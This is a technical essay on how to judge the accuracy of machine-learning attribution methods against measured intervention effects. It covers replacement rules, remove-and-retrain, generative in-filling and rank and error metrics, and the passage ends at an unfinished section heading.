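# Measuring attribution accuracy against the effects of model interventions, and the risk of circular ground truth

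## What does it mean for an attribution to be accurate?

An attribution method scores each of the things that may have contributed to a particular output of a trained machine-learning model. The score, called an *attribution*, is meant to measure how much that thing contributed. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. A common way to decide between methods is to change parts of the model or its input, measure how the output changes, and treat the measured effects as ground truth. If this test relies on the assumptions it is supposed to check, it is circular, and doing well on it is little evidence that a method is accurate.

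A *unit* is anything that receives a score. It can be an input feature, a model component, or a training example.

Input features are the easiest to picture. FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated bird images. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds its own tests on these images. Each bird has six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body), and the combination of part designs determines which of 50 classes it belongs to. A network learns to name the class from the pixels alone. An attribution method then scores the parts of the bird in one image, and an experimenter can check the score for the wings by replacing them with background and measuring how far the network's score for the class falls.

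The induction head is a standard case for internal components, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example. Transformer language models contain many attention heads, modules that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. After the sequence A B C A B, a model with an induction head predicts C, because C followed B the last time. In a small two-layer model, two heads do this together. The first head writes into each position information about the token (a word or piece of a word) just before it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the second B, the induction head uses that information to locate C and retrieve it. A method that scores heads for their contribution to the prediction C should credit both.

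A training example's contribution is harder to see because the example is no longer present when the model produces an output. Suppose that one of ten thousand reviews in a sentiment classifier's training set calls a film "sick" as praise. The attribution of that review for a new one with the same word would be how much the new review's positive score drops if the model is retrained without the first. An example's similarity to the output doesn't measure this effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that retrieves the training documents whose internal representations are closest to that of its output, and the paper's stated claim is similarity, not influence. A retrieved document could be nearly identical to the output and still make no difference, because a hundred others like it would have had the same effect.

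### Truth about the world and truth about the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that people mean two things by the "ground truth" of an explanation. It can refer to the process that generated the data, such as which features make something a bird or make a scan a sign of disease. It can also refer to which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

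When a model relies on a spurious cue, an attribution that looks sensible to people can be wrong about the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network that learned to tell birds from dogs on images whose backgrounds revealed the class. It still reached 97 percent accuracy on test images of sky or bamboo forest with no animal in them. An attribution that highlighted the bird's beak would therefore misrepresent how this network classifies images, even though beaks do distinguish birds from dogs. *ExSum* (2022) gives a medical example, in which a model performs very well by detecting a watermark on the image. A correct attribution gives the watermark an abnormally high score, which looks absurd to a doctor, but the doctor needs to know that the model relies on it.

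What a network relies on can differ from what determines the labels even when the data contain no spurious cue. Some benchmarks generate their labels from a formula with known weights and treat those weights as the correct attributions. But a network trained on those labels may have learned its own approximation to the formula, which the weights don't describe. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore change the trained network's inputs and record its response. From this they derive their *reference*, the set of values they treat as the truth when scoring attributions. Their time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63. They argue that this does not invalidate the test, and that seems right, because a model that is often wrong still responds in a definite way when its input changes.

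### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the model does, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily plausibility is mistaken for faithfulness. One of its examples is a heat map over the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a customer review. The inventors of one method had argued for it because it alone marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person reads the phrase that way, but the heat map cannot establish whether the classifier processes it that way.

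To show how far a model can depart from human reading, Ju and colleagues trained a network based on the language model BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about documents. The network reached 65.7 percent accuracy. The researchers then replaced every question with an empty string and reran the network. It kept its original answer on 64.0 percent of the problems (68.4 percent of those it had answered correctly and 55.4 percent of those it had answered incorrectly). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. With four options per problem, about a quarter of the answers would stay the same by chance.

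A human annotator would mark the question as essential nearly every time. For many of these predictions, an attribution that assigns the question almost no importance may be more faithful, but a comparison with the annotator would count it as an error. The experiment does not prove that the network made no use of the question when it was present. The question may have been enough to support the answer, with the document and options also enough to support it when the question was removed. Either possibility is enough to rule out the human annotations as a reference.

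Human annotations still have some value as evidence, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. Many attribution methods never use them, so if a method's scores match what people marked, the match probably reflects something in the model. A mismatch doesn't prove that the method is inaccurate. Even a perfect match doesn't prove accuracy, because, as Sarpong and Commey note, an attribution can coincide with the box a person drew around an object while the model relies on pixels outside the box.

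### Accuracy relative to an intervention

The remaining option is to experiment on the model. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a unit, after which the rest of the computation runs again (or, for a training example, the training). Before it can yield a number, the evaluator has to fix several things:

- the model and the units;
- the *replacement rule*, meaning what goes in place of whatever the intervention takes out, such as zero, an average, or a value from another input;
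- the output measure M, for instance the probability of the predicted class, or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability;
- the inputs, and whether to average over them.

The *measured effect* of unit j is then

e_j = M(original) − M(unit j changed).

A positive value means that the unit was raising the output, and a negative value means that it was lowering it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same expression, with different letters, for the parts of a bird, Barez and colleagues for attention heads and other components, and Madsen and colleagues for the tokens of a text. A method that gives each unit j a score a_j is accurate to the extent that the scores predict the effects e_j. The evaluator's choices together define the *target quantity*, the exact number that an attribution should estimate. No one can judge whether an attribution is accurate until someone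 has specified this quantity.

Researchers study internal components mainly through two interventions. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation (the numbers it passes on during a run) with zero, an average or some other reference value, and lets the later layers compute as usual. *Activation patching* replaces it with the activation from a run on a different input. For example, one could run a model on A B D A B, save the output of its induction head, and insert it into a run on A B C A B. If the prediction moves from C towards D, the head's output carried information about which token to predict.

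It is sometimes necessary to decide which run counts as the original. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The re-expression is imperfect, so it can change the model's behaviour even when no feature is removed. The study therefore uses a run with the re-expression and no removal as its original, which keeps the autoencoder's own error out of e_j. It measures the effects on the language model, although the scores under test explain the output of a probe, a separate classifier that reads the activations. The stated reason is that the explanation is nominally about the language model. This choice is defensible, but it makes a poor result harder to interpret, because the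 scores may be bad or the probe may depend on features that the language model does not use.

### How the scores arise, and why they can differ without error

Attribution methods do not all estimate the same e_j. The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when a unit changes by a tiny amount. It takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network gives the rates for all inputs at once, but the rate at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1, the slope is only about 0.034, yet resetting x to 0 lowers the output by about 0.993.

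*Integrated gradients* avoids the problem by moving in small steps from a baseline input to the actual one, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying each feature's average by the distance that feature moved. For the curve above, with a baseline of 0, it returns the full 0.993. *Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To compute a feature's value, one starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, records how much the output rises when that feature is added, and averages the rise over all possible orders. The evaluator again chooses what "absent" means, and one common choice is to replace missing features with baseline values.

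A small example from Sarpong and Commey shows the consequences. The model multiplies two features, f = x₁ · x₂, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. The table compares three kinds of score with the measured effects under two replacement rules. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for x₁ and the second is for x₂.

| | Replace with (0, 0) | Replace with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect, each feature changed alone | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
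| Measured effect, both changed together | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times size of change | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |

In the column for (0, 0), an evaluator who changes one feature at a time will find the gradient exactly right and the other two methods off by half. An evaluator who changes both features together and adds up the scores to get a prediction will find that Shapley values and integrated gradients correctly predict the drop of 1, while the gradient predicts a drop of 2. All three methods are working correctly. They disagree because each feature is indispensable to the product, and there are two reasonable ways to assign credit for that. With the other replacement rule, the disagreement disappears, although the model and the input are unchanged.

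### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs build this dependence into their definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions.

*Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of every intervention in the family. If Δ is the observed change in the output under an intervention and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores alone, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ must hold. In the product example, take the family of three interventions that set x₁, x₂, or both to zero. Each intervention changes the output by 1, so exact additive scores would have to be 1 and 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. The best compromise is ⅔ for each feature, which misses all three effects by ⅓. No additive attribution of this output is therefore faithful for that family at a tolerance below ⅓.

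*Validity* requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states. If a network was never trained on inputs with missing parts, its response to one may reflect how it handles unfamiliar data more than the role of the missing part. FunnyBirds addresses this by including birds with missing parts in the training images. Madsen and colleagues train their language model to fill in masked tokens, so it is already familiar with masks when they are used to remove tokens.

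The validity condition is more contestable than agreement. It suits a company that designs its models to meet it, and it rules out many experiments on ordinary models, which weren't trained to do so. Barez and colleagues define attribution faithfulness as agreement with intervention effects, without a validity condition. But an effect measured on a bizarre input, though real, may have little to do with how the model normally operates, and without the condition, evaluators have to notice this themselves.

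Both conditions concern numbers, which can be correct even when the variable they describe is mislabelled. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's score may perfectly predict the effect of editing it, but someone reading the label would still misunderstand what the model had used.

### Who chooses the truth

Measured effects are facts about the model. Anyone who makes the same change to the same model on the same input, and reads the same output, will get the same number. But the evaluator chooses which of these facts to treat as ground truth. One test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) counts a feature as important if perturbing it makes the output vary more than perturbing 80 percent of the other features does, within a neighbourhood that the researchers construct around each example.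 Lowering the threshold to 70 percent would reclassify some unimportant features as important without changing the model.

Ju and colleagues even classify such perturbation tests as attribution methods. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends testing attribution methods on models that are certain to use known features before analysing the real model. Nobody knows in advance which features the real model uses, and whoever chooses the interventions also chooses what counts as an accurate attribution.

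## Which interventions should define the truth?

Two evaluators can intervene on the same model at the same input, make no mistakes, and still arrive at different references. A function of three inputs is enough to show this:

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 5. For now, removing a unit means setting it to 0.

### Removing, adding and averaging

Suppose an evaluator starts from the full input and removes one unit at a time. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3. Removing either x₂ or x₃ eliminates the whole product and lowers the output by 2. The reference is therefore (3, 2, 2).

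Adding each unit alone to the empty input (0, 0, 0) gives a different reference, (3, 0, 0). Adding x₁ raises the output by 3, but adding only x₂ or only x₃ changes nothing because their product is still zero.

Shapley values average each unit's contribution over every order of adding the units. Here x₂ adds 2 in the half of the orders where x₃ comes before it, and nothing in the other half. Its average is 1, so the values are (3, 1, 1).

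| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the full input | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Add one unit to the empty input | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The attribution method in the last row agrees perfectly with single removal and with no other row. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 would give (3, 1, 1), matching the Shapley values, so the choice between single removal and Shapley values as ground truth determines which of the two methods scores higher.

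In this example x₁ has the largest score in every row, but with other coefficients the choice of intervention can change which input scores highest. If the 2 becomes a 4, single removal gives (3, 4, 4) and ranks x₁ last, while single addition gives (3, 0, 0) and Shapley values give (3, 2, 2), so both rank it first.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, conclude that one test should not be used to judge methods with different goals. For example, a gradient isn't meant to divide the output into shares, so it isn't a defect if its values sum to 7 when the output is 5. This seems right, but if each method is judged only by a test that suits its goal, no test can show that a method is bad. The evaluator therefore has to choose the target quantity for some reason other than the method's own definition.

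### Redundancy and self-repair

Unlike a product, which needs every factor, the OR function outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. At (1, 1), removing either input changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, but removing both takes the output to 0. Single removal therefore gives scores of (0, 0) to two inputs on which the output depends entirely. Adding each input alone, starting from (0, 0), gives scores of (1, 1), and Shapley values give (½, ½). Written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the function has a gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 1), so gradient times input again agrees perfectly with single removal, but here both fail to detect any of the output's dependence on the two inputs.

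Real inputs contain a lot of such redundancy. A film review may call the film both "superb" and "wonderful", when either word would be enough to show a positive verdict. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Removing one pixel is therefore usually a poor test of whether the model uses that part of the image.

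When an experimenter ablates a component of a network, later components sometimes make up some of the loss. This is called *self-repair*. It differs from ordinary redundancy because the backup may contribute nothing until the ablation happens.

In a toy example, a main component contributes a = 1, a backup contributes b = 1 − a, and the output is a + b. The backup therefore contributes 0 in the original run. Ablating the main component sets a to 0 and raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the measured effect is 0. Shapley values, computed with each component either running or set to zero, are ½ for each, which gives the backup half the credit even though it contributed nothing in the original run. If the experimenter holds the backup at 0 while ablating the main component, the output falls to 0 and the measured effect is 1.

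I don't think any of these numbers is the single correct measure of the main component's contribution. Someone who wants to know what produced the output in this run should hold the backup fixed. But if the goal is to predict what the model will do once the component is permanently disabled, the backup should be allowed to respond, and 0 is then the right answer.

Removing units in groups reveals both redundancy and backups, but the number of groups grows quickly, and twenty units already have more than a million subsets. Evaluators therefore sample some groups, or they remove units cumulatively in the order an attribution method ranks them and plot the output after each removal, which produces a *deletion curve*.

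### What goes in place of a removed unit

Setting a unit to 0 is only one replacement rule, and 0 is often a meaningful value. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. A pixel value of 0 is black, so setting part of a black cat to 0 paints it black instead of removing it, and the classifier may become more confident.

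The average can be a value that the feature never takes, even though it looks more neutral. Suppose a model squares a feature that is always either −1 or 1. Replacing the feature with its average, 0, lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the feature counts as decisive. *Resampling*, which means taking the value from another randomly chosen example, always leaves the output at 1, so the feature counts as irrelevant. Both results are true of this model, because it needs a value of size 1 but the sign makes no difference. A weakness of resampling is that it can combine values that never occur together, such as the beak of a duck and the body of an eagle.

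A *counterfactual* value comes from an input that the experimenter chose because it should lead to a different answer, so the effect depends on that choice. In the three-variable model, taking replacement values from (1, 0, 1) gives effects of (0, 2, 0). The unit x₁ scores 3 in every row of the table above, but its effect here is 0 because it has the same value in both inputs. Counterfactual values can therefore help find what separates two cases, but not what they have in common.

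Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, apply the counterfactual idea to photographs. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw the regions that an attribution method scores highest, from 10 to 50 percent of the image, with the name of the classifier's second-choice class as the prompt. The attribution does well if the classifier then switches to that class, so a switch to an unrelated class no longer counts in its favour.

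Changing the rule altered the ranking of the methods. With deletion, blurring and average colours, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the best method on all the convolutional networks. With redrawing, Grad-CAM or FullGrad was best. Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions, whereas SmoothGrad's high scores are scattered over the image.

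Cohen and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's earlier success to the strange images that scattered deletions produce. They may be right, but their own test could be biased in the opposite direction. The generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so they first average the scores over patches 16 pixels wide, which has little effect on a method whose maps are already coarse. The test covers only images whose second-choice class Stable Diffusion can draw. When the classifier does switch, the number of points depends on comparing the maps that the method being judged made before and after the redrawing, so a method's own output affects its score. A user study found that people's preferences agreed better with this ranking than with the older ones, but that is evidence only of plausibility to people.

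### How far the replacement rule can move a verdict

Another option for text is to delete tokens and close the gap. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares deletion with *retrieval in-filling*, which replaces the missing tokens with stretches of text from other examples. It tests seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: the sentiment of single sentences, the sentiment of long film reviews, the topic of news items, and whether one sentence follows from another. The scores came from two attribution methods, one based on gradients and the other on the weight that the model's attention heads put on each token.

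Their test keeps the 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and removes the rest. It then computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and the empty input gives 0.50, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79 percent. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The *win rate* is the share of random sets with lower retention than the attribution's set, and a useless attribution would average 50 percent.

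Comparing with random sets is an improvement on reporting the raw retention. Deleting four fifths of a sentence damages almost any prediction, but the random sets involve the same amount of deletion, so the comparison removes the damage common to all of them and leaves the damage that depends on which tokens stay.

The largest gap between the two rules was 44 percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the sentence-inference task. Attention scores had a win rate of 86.4 percent under deletion and 42.6 percent under in-filling, while the win rate for gradient scores barely changed, from 83.7 to 83.4 percent. An evaluator who deletes tokens would slightly prefer attention, but one who fills them in would conclude that gradients are good and attention is worse than guessing.

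This case is an outlier. Across the 21 pairings of a model with one of three short-text tasks, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in 67 percent of pairings. On long film reviews, in-filling usually gave the higher rate. Attention's score on Llama 3.2, for example, was 71.3 percent under deletion and 91.8 percent under in-filling. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, while in-filling preserves its length.

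The paper also reports that attributions did worse than random in nearly a third of cases. This count is correct, since 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method have win rates below 50 percent under deletion. But several of these are at 48 or 49 percent, and only two are below 40, the paper's cut-off for colouring a result as anti-faithful. "No better than random" would describe most of them more fairly.

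The ranking of attribution methods also depends on how many tokens the test keeps. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients scored 54.5 percent and attention 47.2 percent when the test kept a tenth of the tokens. When it kept half, attention scored 66.6 percent and gradients 42.0 percent.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rules and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement does rule out an artefact peculiar to one rule, but their check of this advice is weak. They examined four cases where the gradient had picked the word "a" over obvious sentiment words, and both rules gave a win rate of 0. They also seem to have classed their examples of known good attributions as good because of their high win rates, which the check was supposed to validate.

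The two rules also test the kept tokens differently. Deletion tests whether those tokens alone lead the model to the right answer, while in-filling tests whether they still do so alongside text from other examples, which may point to a different answer. A large gap between the results can therefore come from the model's behavior and doesn't necessarily mean that either rule is flawed.

### Retraining on the damaged inputs

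Wang and Wang give an example of how much the strangeness of an altered input can matter. When they masked pixels in ImageNet photographs, the performance of the image classifier VGG-16 fell faster if they chose the pixels at random than if they followed the ranking from Grad-CAM. The likelier explanation is that scattered holes disturb the classifier more than a single hole of the same area, not that a random ranking explains the classifier better than Grad-CAM does.

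In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the strangeness by training a new model on inputs with the same kind of damage. Their procedure is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, set out its steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 30 percent of them, with a fixed value.
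4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the modified training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
6. Repeat for other percentages.

Low accuracy counts as a good result, since it suggests that the attribution found the pixels that matter. The new classifier was trained on thousands of images with holes in them, so unfamiliarity no longer explains its mistakes.

The drawback is that ROAR measures how well a new model can predict the label from the remaining pixels, rather than which pixels the original model used. Suppose two pixels in a data set always have the same value, and either one reveals the class. If the original classifier uses only the left pixel, an accurate attribution method will attribute the prediction to that pixel. When ROAR blanks it and trains a new classifier, the new classifier learns to use the right pixel. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution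 method gets a bad score even though it was correct.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe another way for information to survive in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay, and these are often informative. Even a feature that is a sign of the correct class can get a negative score. If the correct class and its only rival are otherwise level, and a feature adds 1 to the logit of the correct class and 2 to the logit of the rival, the probability of the correct class falls from 50 to about 27 percent. The feature's score for that probability is therefore negative, but a newly trained model can still use the feature.

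Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest, so that high accuracy after retraining is the good result. This tests whether the chosen units are enough, as in the second row of the table, rather than whether the model can do without them, as in the first. They also propose retraining only the last layer, which keeps most of the original model in place and takes much less compute.

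With 90 percent of the pixels removed, ROAR rated all three gradient-based methods tested as worse than random. When the top 10 percent were kept instead, integrated gradients scored best on all three small data sets. The paper counts this as confirmation because theory predicted it. But the test removed pixels by setting them to the same baseline that integrated gradients uses in its calculation, which gives that method an advantage unrelated to the model. On SwinT, a larger transformer-based classifier, integrated gradients did barely better than random.

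### The shape of the hole

Rong and colleagues found a more basic problem with retraining. The shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new classifier can then use the position of the blank area instead. Its accuracy stays perfect, so the good attribution gets the worst possible score.

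To test how much this matters, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method had selected. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network predicted the correct class almost 80 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the image after removal and filling. Then

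I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side governs how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. When a fixed colour fills the holes, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is 0 and nothing offsets the second.

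Rong and colleagues make missing pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When missing pixels are adjacent, their values depend on each other, so the method solves for them together as a system of equations. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their smoothness.

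The method of filling in removed pixels had a large effect on the rankings. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scoring first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the neighbour-based filling. Among the four variants of integrated gradients, one came last in one removal order and first in the other with the fixed colour, but first in both with the neighbour-based filling.

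With the new filling, retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so the resulting method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), omits it. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

These figures show consistency, which is weaker than accuracy. We should not expect the two removal orders to agree completely. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first is close to removing units from the full input, while removing the lowest-scoring first tests the top pixels on their own. For an OR function or a product, these tests legitimately give different answers. Rong and colleagues also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable. But changing only how the removed pixels were filled in raised the correlation from about zero to 0.61, so most of the original disagreement probably came from the leak.

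### Better scores from blurring

Song and colleagues show that blurring an attribution map can improve its score on both ROAR and ROAD. The blur is computed from the map alone, without access to the image, the label or the classifier. By the data processing inequality, the blurred map therefore can't contain any information about the classifier that the original map lacked.

Blurring nonetheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. The comparisons covered three image data sets, nine attribution or baseline maps and three removal percentages.

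The shape of the removed region again appears to be the reason, but in a different way. A comparison on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depended on the classifier. After retraining with half of each image removed, accuracy was 71 percent for scattered pixels and 28 percent for rectangles. A new classifier can recover most of the content of a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the content in the middle of a large hole. Blurring gathers scattered high scores into patches, and removing patches destroys more of the image's content.

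In Wang and Wang's test, which had no retraining, scattered masking did more damage than masking Grad-CAM's compact regions. With retraining, masking compact regions does more damage than scattered masking. The models and data differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the mask's shape affects the result under both protocols and that retraining reverses which shape does more damage.

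The same paper constructs a small example in which an attribution that doesn't depend on the model scores better on ROAR than one that does. The data consist of two random bits, and the label equals the first. The first attribution reports which bit is important to a given model, and for half of the models this is the second bit. Removing the second bit leaves the first, so a retrained model can still predict the label. The other attribution always reports the first bit, whatever the model. Removing that bit reduces retrained accuracy to chance, which is the best possible ROAR score.

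The blurring result needs a slightly more careful reading than the paper gives it, because a map that contains no new information can still be a better estimate. Averaging ten thermometer readings adds no information about the temperature, but the average is still closer to it than most of the readings. Some of the blurred maps may likewise have been better guides to which regions the classifier uses. That explanation doesn't work for the rectangles, because they were random, and the difference between 71 and 28 percent is as large as most differences between real attribution methods are likely to be.

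### Filling the hole with a generated image

Zhu and colleagues keep the original classifier without retraining it and try to make the altered images realistic. Their method, FUD, fills the removed regions with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They use one trained on ImageNet.

The filling starts with noise in the removed region and the original pixels everywhere else. At each step, the generator nudges the image towards something more like its training data, and the program resets the kept pixels to their original values. Left alone, this could undo the removal: a generator that sees a beak will tend to draw a bird around it. So after about 5 percent of the steps, Zhu and colleagues add a second push, away from whatever would support the class in question. The direction of each step is then

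∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

where P(x) is the probability of the image according to the generator and P(y | x) is the probability of class y according to a classifier. In their derivation, this is the same classifier whose attributions are under test. The test removes the lowest-scoring features first, and an attribution does well if the classifier stays confident on images that keep only the features it scored highly.

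Zhu and colleagues' altered images are more realistic than those from the standard insertion and deletion tests. They ran a detector for unusual inputs on both sets, using a scale where 1 means it always tells altered images from real photographs and 0.5 means it can't. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on the standard images and 0.69 on theirs. The classifier's confidence also declined more steadily as they removed more of the image. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

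Steadiness is a doubtful sign of quality. If a classifier computes something like an OR of two regions, the correct curve stays flat until both are gone and then drops. Some of the steadiness may come from the push against the class, because a larger hole gives the program more room to draw things that lower the classifier's confidence. The main experiments included no case where the right answer was known in advance, so they show that the images look better but not that the verdicts are better.

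The in-filling also brings in assumptions that a grey square doesn't. The measured effect depends on what the generator has learned about which things usually appear together. A different generator would fill the region differently and could give a different effect for the same classifier and region. The term P(y | x) brings in a gradient of the classifier with respect to its input, which most of the eleven attribution methods that Zhu and colleagues compare also use. If that gradient is misleading for some image, it may distort both the attribution and the test. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

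### What each intervention measures

Most of the disagreements above go away once the evaluator says what the intervention is for.

| Intervention | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the full input | Whether the output needs this unit when all the others are present |
| Add one unit to an empty input | Whether this unit is enough by itself |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | How much the unit adds on average, including in combinations that never occur |
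| Ablate a component and let the rest respond | What the model would do without it |
| Ablate a component and hold its backups fixed | What the component supplied in this run |
| Replace with zero or an average | How the output differs from its value at that particular reference point |
| Resample from other examples | Whether the model uses what is specific to this value |
| Replace with a counterfactual value | What separates this input from one chosen alternative |
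| Keep the top tokens and delete the rest | Whether they are enough with nothing around them |
| Keep the top tokens and fill in the rest | Whether they prevail over unrelated text |
| Remove, then retrain | How well a new model could predict the label from what is left |
| Fill with a generator, pushing against the class | How confident the classifier stays when the kept parts appear in a plausible image with little other support for the class |

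Unlike the other interventions, remove-and-retrain measures a different model from the one the attribution describes, so it shouldn't supply the reference for claims about what an existing model does. It can be the right test of which features of a data set carry information about the labels, for instance when deciding which measurements a hospital can stop collecting.

For the others, the choice depends on how someone will use the scores. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour by removing a component needs the effect of removing it while the rest of the model is free to respond, and should test groups of components as well as single ones. A doctor who wants to know why a scan got a different diagnosis from last year's needs the counterfactual effect, with last year's scan as the alternative. If the scores will serve several purposes, an evaluator can report several references side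 by side, as Basu and Chakraborty do with their two rules. An attribution method that does well on one reference should then be trusted only for the purpose that reference serves.

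## How should agreement with the measured effects be scored?

After measuring the effects, an evaluator compares them with the attributions. The two rarely match exactly, and the way the evaluator scores the mismatch can determine which attribution method ranks first, as an example with six units shows.

| Unit | Measured effect | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
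| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Method A doubles every value. Method B gets the three large effects exactly right and shuffles the three tiny ones. Method C gets every size right but reports the negative effect as positive.

### Order and size

*Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the units. Rank the units by effect, rank them again by attribution, and let d_j be the difference between unit j's two ranks. With n units and no ties,

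ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Method A scores 1, because doubling doesn't change the order. Method B misplaces units 4, 5 and 6 by two, one and one places, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.829. Method C moves unit 3 from last place to third and the three tiny units down one place each, so the squared differences add up to 12 and ρ = 0.657.

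*Mean absolute error* compares the sizes:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |a_j − e_j|

The error is 0.188 for method A, 0.0067 for method B and 0.067 for method C. Method A therefore has the best rank correlation and the worst error. Its error is the easiest to correct, because halving the scores removes it if the factor of two is the same on other inputs. Rescaling would not remove method C's error.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of numbers fit a straight line. Like Spearman correlation, it ignores a change of scale, but it gives large effects more weight than small ones. Method B scores 0.999 and method C scores 0.817.

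These scores all treat the units one at a time. *Infidelity* extends the error to changes in several units at once. It is the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs, averaged over many random perturbations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write infidelity and seven other metrics in a common form in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

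### Sign and retrieval

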